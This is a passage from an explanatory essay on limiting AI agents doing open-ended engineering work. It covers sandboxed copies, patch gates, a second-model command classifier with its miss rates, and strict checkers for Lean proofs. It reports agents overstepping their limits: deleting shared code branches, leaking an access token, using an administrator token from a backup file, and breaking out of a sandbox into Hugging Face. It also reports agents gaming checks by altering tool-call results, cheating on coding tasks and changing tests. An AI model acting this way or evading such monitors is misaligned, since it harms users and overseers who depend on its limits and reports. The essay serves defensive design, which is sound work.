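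Some of the pressure is justified, since reviewing every $40 refund would waste money and the reviewers' attention. To resist the rest, the shop should write down its promotion rules before anyone sees the results, and let the manager responsible for wrong refunds decide, rather than the one whose budget pays for the reviews. If the responsible manager wants to promote the agent early, the shop can at least record the exception and lower the hourly cap until it has the missing evidence.

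## Where the methods weaken: open-ended tasks

Suppose the shop's checkout page starts taking eight seconds to load instead of the usual half second, and the engineers ask an agent to find the cause and fix it. This is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody can fully specify its steps, tools or success criteria in advance. The cause could be a missing database index, a full disk, a slow payment provider or last night's code change. Companies already give agents work like this. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story, reports that the coding agent Devin can monitor a live system and investigate a spike on its own.

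The refund agent has three tools, but this agent needs a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer. Shell access weakens nearly every method the shop has used so far.

### Why the earlier methods lose their hold

Nobody can write a workflow for the task, because each finding determines the next step. The agent should look at the queries if the database is busy and at the network if it is idle. A workflow as general as "measure, guess, test, fix" would fit every case but would not prevent any mistake. Alibaba's fixed procedure for servers that run out of memory worked because its engineers already understood that kind of fault. A program written before the agent reads any data, as in CaMeL, would probably be out of date after the first measurement.

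The list of possible failures is also open-ended. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third that tried to alter the structure of a production database. All three were trying to help but went further than the user intended. An engineer worried about a slow page might not have listed any of these failures.

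A policy check can read a refund's amount, but it can't in general read a shell command's effects. Suppose the agent proposes this:

```
rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR"/*
```

The command deletes everything in the folder whose name is stored in `CACHE_DIR`. If that name is blank, the command starts deleting the whole disk. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their insurance scheme for agents: a rule can require the user to approve the exact command, but it can't check what the command then did. A person who approves the line above therefore hasn't learned which files will disappear. A command such as `./cleanup.sh` reveals even less, since everything depends on the script. Better analysis software can't fully solve this, because no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever delete a file. (This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide in every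 case whether another will finish.)

Past success is also weaker evidence on open-ended tasks. The shop could test its refund agent on 3,000 requests in three days, but if it has 20 slow-service investigations a year, it would need 150 years to collect 3,000 of them. Twenty investigations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, and that estimate assumes the next fault resembles the earlier ones. The Princeton study also found that reliability improved less on general tasks than in customer service.

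Having a person approve each command doesn't solve this problem. An investigation might take 200 commands, which is more than three hours of review at a minute each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that reviewers would miss more dangerous commands as a 200-command investigation went on.

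### Limits that work without knowing the steps

The engineers can let the agent choose its own steps if they control the environment it works in and what leaves that environment. They could give it a copy of the checkout system, with the same code, a database of invented customers and a recording of yesterday's traffic to replay. The copy has no production credentials and no internet access. If the agent deletes the database, the engineers throw the copy away and start another.

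A budget, such as four hours, $100 in model fees and ten copies, limits what a confused agent can waste. Computing resources need limits as well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk or processing power ran out. Anthropic then gave each agent its own virtual machine.

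Only a patch, a proposed change to the code, may leave the copy. Before anyone deploys it, ordinary code at the exit checks that:

- the patch changes only the checkout service, not its tests or its permissions;
- all existing tests still pass;
- the page loads within half a second on the replayed traffic;
- every order in the replay comes to the same total as before.

The gate works the same way however the agent found the fix, whether it took 20 commands or 2,000. A person can read one patch instead of hundreds of commands, and may read it more carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with. The shop can send 1% of customers to the patched version first and have code switch them back if errors rise.

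A gate has to refuse forbidden requests whatever credentials come with them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes tests of four coding agents. In one run, an agent tried to clear a lock with a request that purges a calendar. The gate refused seven times, even though the agent's credentials included an administrator's token from a backup file. A written rule alone would not have stopped that token from working. With a neutral instructions file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. However, the study's analysis code, fixed in advance, returned "no verdict" on every question, so the study is weak evidence of how often gates are necessary.

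This arrangement has three weak points. First, the patch eventually runs in production with production permissions, so a harmful line that passes the gate can do things the agent could not. Second, the copy may fail to reproduce the fault, for example if the real payment provider is slow. The agent would then need production measurements, which the engineers can export as read-only files. Any repair other than a patch, such as restarting a server, would need its own narrow tool and policy check. Third, a capable agent may find a hole in the sandbox, as OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face.

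The engineers should also keep the logs outside the copy. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. It found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

### Formal proof: free search with a strict checker

In 2026, mathematics provided the clearest examples of agents that search freely while code determines which results are accepted. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Even if an agent guesses, goes in circles or misunderstands the problem, the kernel will still reject a wrong proof.

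In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. The agents made many mistakes. One approved a lemma as true after cancelling a term on the wrong side of an equation, then posted a correction when another agent objected. Such errors slowed the work but couldn't make the final theorem wrong, because a false lemma has no valid proof.

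Even here, the checking took some care. The agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately, assuming the smaller theorems it depended on. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one agent wrote that the honest wording was still "pending the independent re-check". The team then took these steps:

1. It recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. It built them as a single project, which fails if any step is missing or if the proof relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
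3. It ran a separate tool to confirm that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement.
4. It ran the proof through a second kernel, which other people had written in a different programming language.

The limit on axioms works like an allowlist, and a bug reported the following month shows why it matters. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. A function that cuts out part of a text gave an empty result by its logical definition but returned the whole text when compiled. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The kernel was sound, but the trick needed an extra axiom that assumes Lean's compiler is correct, so a build that allows only the three standard axioms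 would have rejected it.

In October, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, by some 100 mathematicians, fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. The strict checker caught problems that expert readers had missed, and the work uncovered 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record, along with many small slips.

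Proof suits this method unusually well. One line can state the goal completely, the checker covers every case, and a failed attempt harms nobody. But the checker certifies only correctness. According to Claude's own list of defects, which Anthropic published, the Fermat proof is unreadable as mathematics, about two in five of the statements inside its files are copies, and one Lean upgrade forced individual repairs to 19% of the proof files. These defects don't make the theorem less true, but the shop's engineers would not want them in a checkout service.

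### What tests leave unchecked

Software tests cover only particular cases, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. The agent could make the checkout fast by storing stock levels for an hour instead of looking them up each time. The page would load in half a second and every total in the replay would match, but the shop would sell lamps it no longer has.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites a METR report on a similar problem, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming tasks graded by tests, and a PR is a proposed change. Test results can also give a misleading picture of an agent's ability. The security company Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, almost always by reproducing fixes it had memorised in training. A memorised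 fix may work, but it isn't evidence that the agent can repair a new fault.

An agent can also change the tests. *Assay* (2026) describes a gate that compares the number of tests that ran with the number in earlier accepted results. In one scenario, a script broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the fault and got an approval from an inattentive reviewer. All the remaining tests passed, but the gate refused the change because the count had dropped and no person had signed off on the removal. The gate made the right decision in all 12 scenarios, though its designers wrote the scenarios.

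Sometimes the checks don't run at all. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that had to confirm that a detection system raised no false alarms. For about two weeks, neither of the two tests for false alarms ran, so the gate found no false alarms and reported a pass. The shop can guard against this by running its speed test on the slow version first. If the test doesn't fail there, a pass on the patched version isn't evidence that the patch worked. The gate should also require a record that each test ran, and keep some tests where the agent can't read them.

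Code can check only part of some work. If the managers ask why the checkout was slow, code can confirm that the log entries the agent cites exist, but not that its explanation is right. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, had this difficulty even in a simulated online shop, where a model graded the agents' work against criteria written by people. Such grading may miss a lot. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) cites an audit in which a model judging a deployed agent caught about 18% of the cases it should have (its recall).

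| Work | What code can check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, against a fixed statement | The statement may not express what people meant, and the proof may be unreadable |
| Faster checkout | Speed and totals in the cases tried | Anything the tests and the replay don't cover |
| Explanation of the slowdown | Whether the cited log entries exist | The explanation itself |

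For work in the last row, the shop can treat the agent's output as a draft and let a person decide what to do with it.

### Letting a second model approve commands

Some open-ended tasks can't be done in a disposable copy. A developer's agent, for example, often needs the internet, real accounts and shared servers. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model approves most commands, has been the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans since August 2026.

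The second model, a classifier, works in two stages. First, a fast filter decides only whether to block the action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Its instructions include more than 20 rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and searching for usable credentials. If the action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach.

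The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. However, if the agent cancels "job 123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic published these error rates with the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

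| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an investigation with 200 commands has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, which usually only requires a retry. The 17% miss rate comes from so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

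In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. An instruction like "do whatever it takes to fix the checkout" could cause the same kind of error.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of the attacks on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on Anthropic's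 latest models without any safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

*Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with far worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied how specific and how risky requests were, for tasks such as cleaning up branches or restarting services. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Judging by the counts, 51 of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code lets some kinds of action through unchecked. The classifier missed 70% of the excessive actions it did check. As besthub.dev notes, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real use, not deliberately varied requests. The difference suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want. Anthropic has strengthened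 the classifier since its first release.

Like a second model that reviews refunds, the classifier can judge cases that no fixed rule covers, but it can't give a guarantee. An agent without a production credential can't use one in any command. If it has one, a classifier with a 17% miss rate would let through about 17 of every 100 attempts to misuse the credential. Auto mode now has "hard denies", categories such as sending secrets outside the company that it should never approve, but a model still decides whether an action belongs in one.

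The shop can use a sandbox for the losses it can't accept and a classifier for the rest. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

### Do stronger models make hand-built structure obsolete?

Some developers think much of this engineering will soon be unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) observes that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

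Anthropic reports that the first attempts at the Fermat proof, for example, failed because the agents lost track of the project. The effort succeeded after it moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a graph of all the theorems and showed which ones were ready to prove. By November, a team of 1,000 agents on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 needed neither the platform nor a researcher's direction. They had a shell, a file editor, Lean, version control and a shared database that they organised themselves. According to Martin, they finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

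The same may apply to the step limits on production agents. Ritchie and colleagues tested models from late 2025 on 150 customer-service tasks, and the best one failed about 40% of them. They suggested that such failures explained the limits. If so, companies should relax the limits as models improve.

In *Fences, not Sandboxes*, Yegge (2026) goes further and predicts that AIs will be governed by laws rather than by programs that try to contain them. Yegge argues that the focus on control made sense for weaker models with poor judgement. Yegge runs 50 to 60 agents, mainly to develop a video game, but this is one enthusiast's experience over ten weeks with Claude Fable 5, and it can't show how often such agents would do serious damage elsewhere.

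The November proof is also weaker evidence against structure than it appears. The agents received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and a lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. The model, the number of agents and the starting material changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Axiom's staff were still directing their agents in October. The staff had given the agents an initial plan of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues call a blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

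In November, Anthropic removed structure that helped the agents do the work but kept the limits on what they could affect. Each agent ran in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a grader checked each proof submitted to the shared project.

The two kinds of structure need separate decisions. A theorem graph, a prescribed order of steps or a reminder to make a plan helps the agent do the task. A team can test whether it still helps by running the agent with and without it, and remove it if the results are just as good. Credentials, sandboxes, caps and gates limit what the agent is allowed to do. A high success rate isn't enough reason to remove them, because they are there for the runs that go wrong.

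Better models may make limits on authority more important. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but more capable agents get more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If mistakes become ten times rarer while the possible damage grows a hundredfold, the expected loss is ten times higher.

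Some structure both guides the model and limits what it can do. The shop's refund workflow sets the model's next step, which a stronger model may not need, but it also blocks the refund tool until code has checked the order. Before the shop replaces the workflow with an agent that chooses its own steps, it should list every limit the workflow enforces and move each one into the policy check or the agent's permissions.
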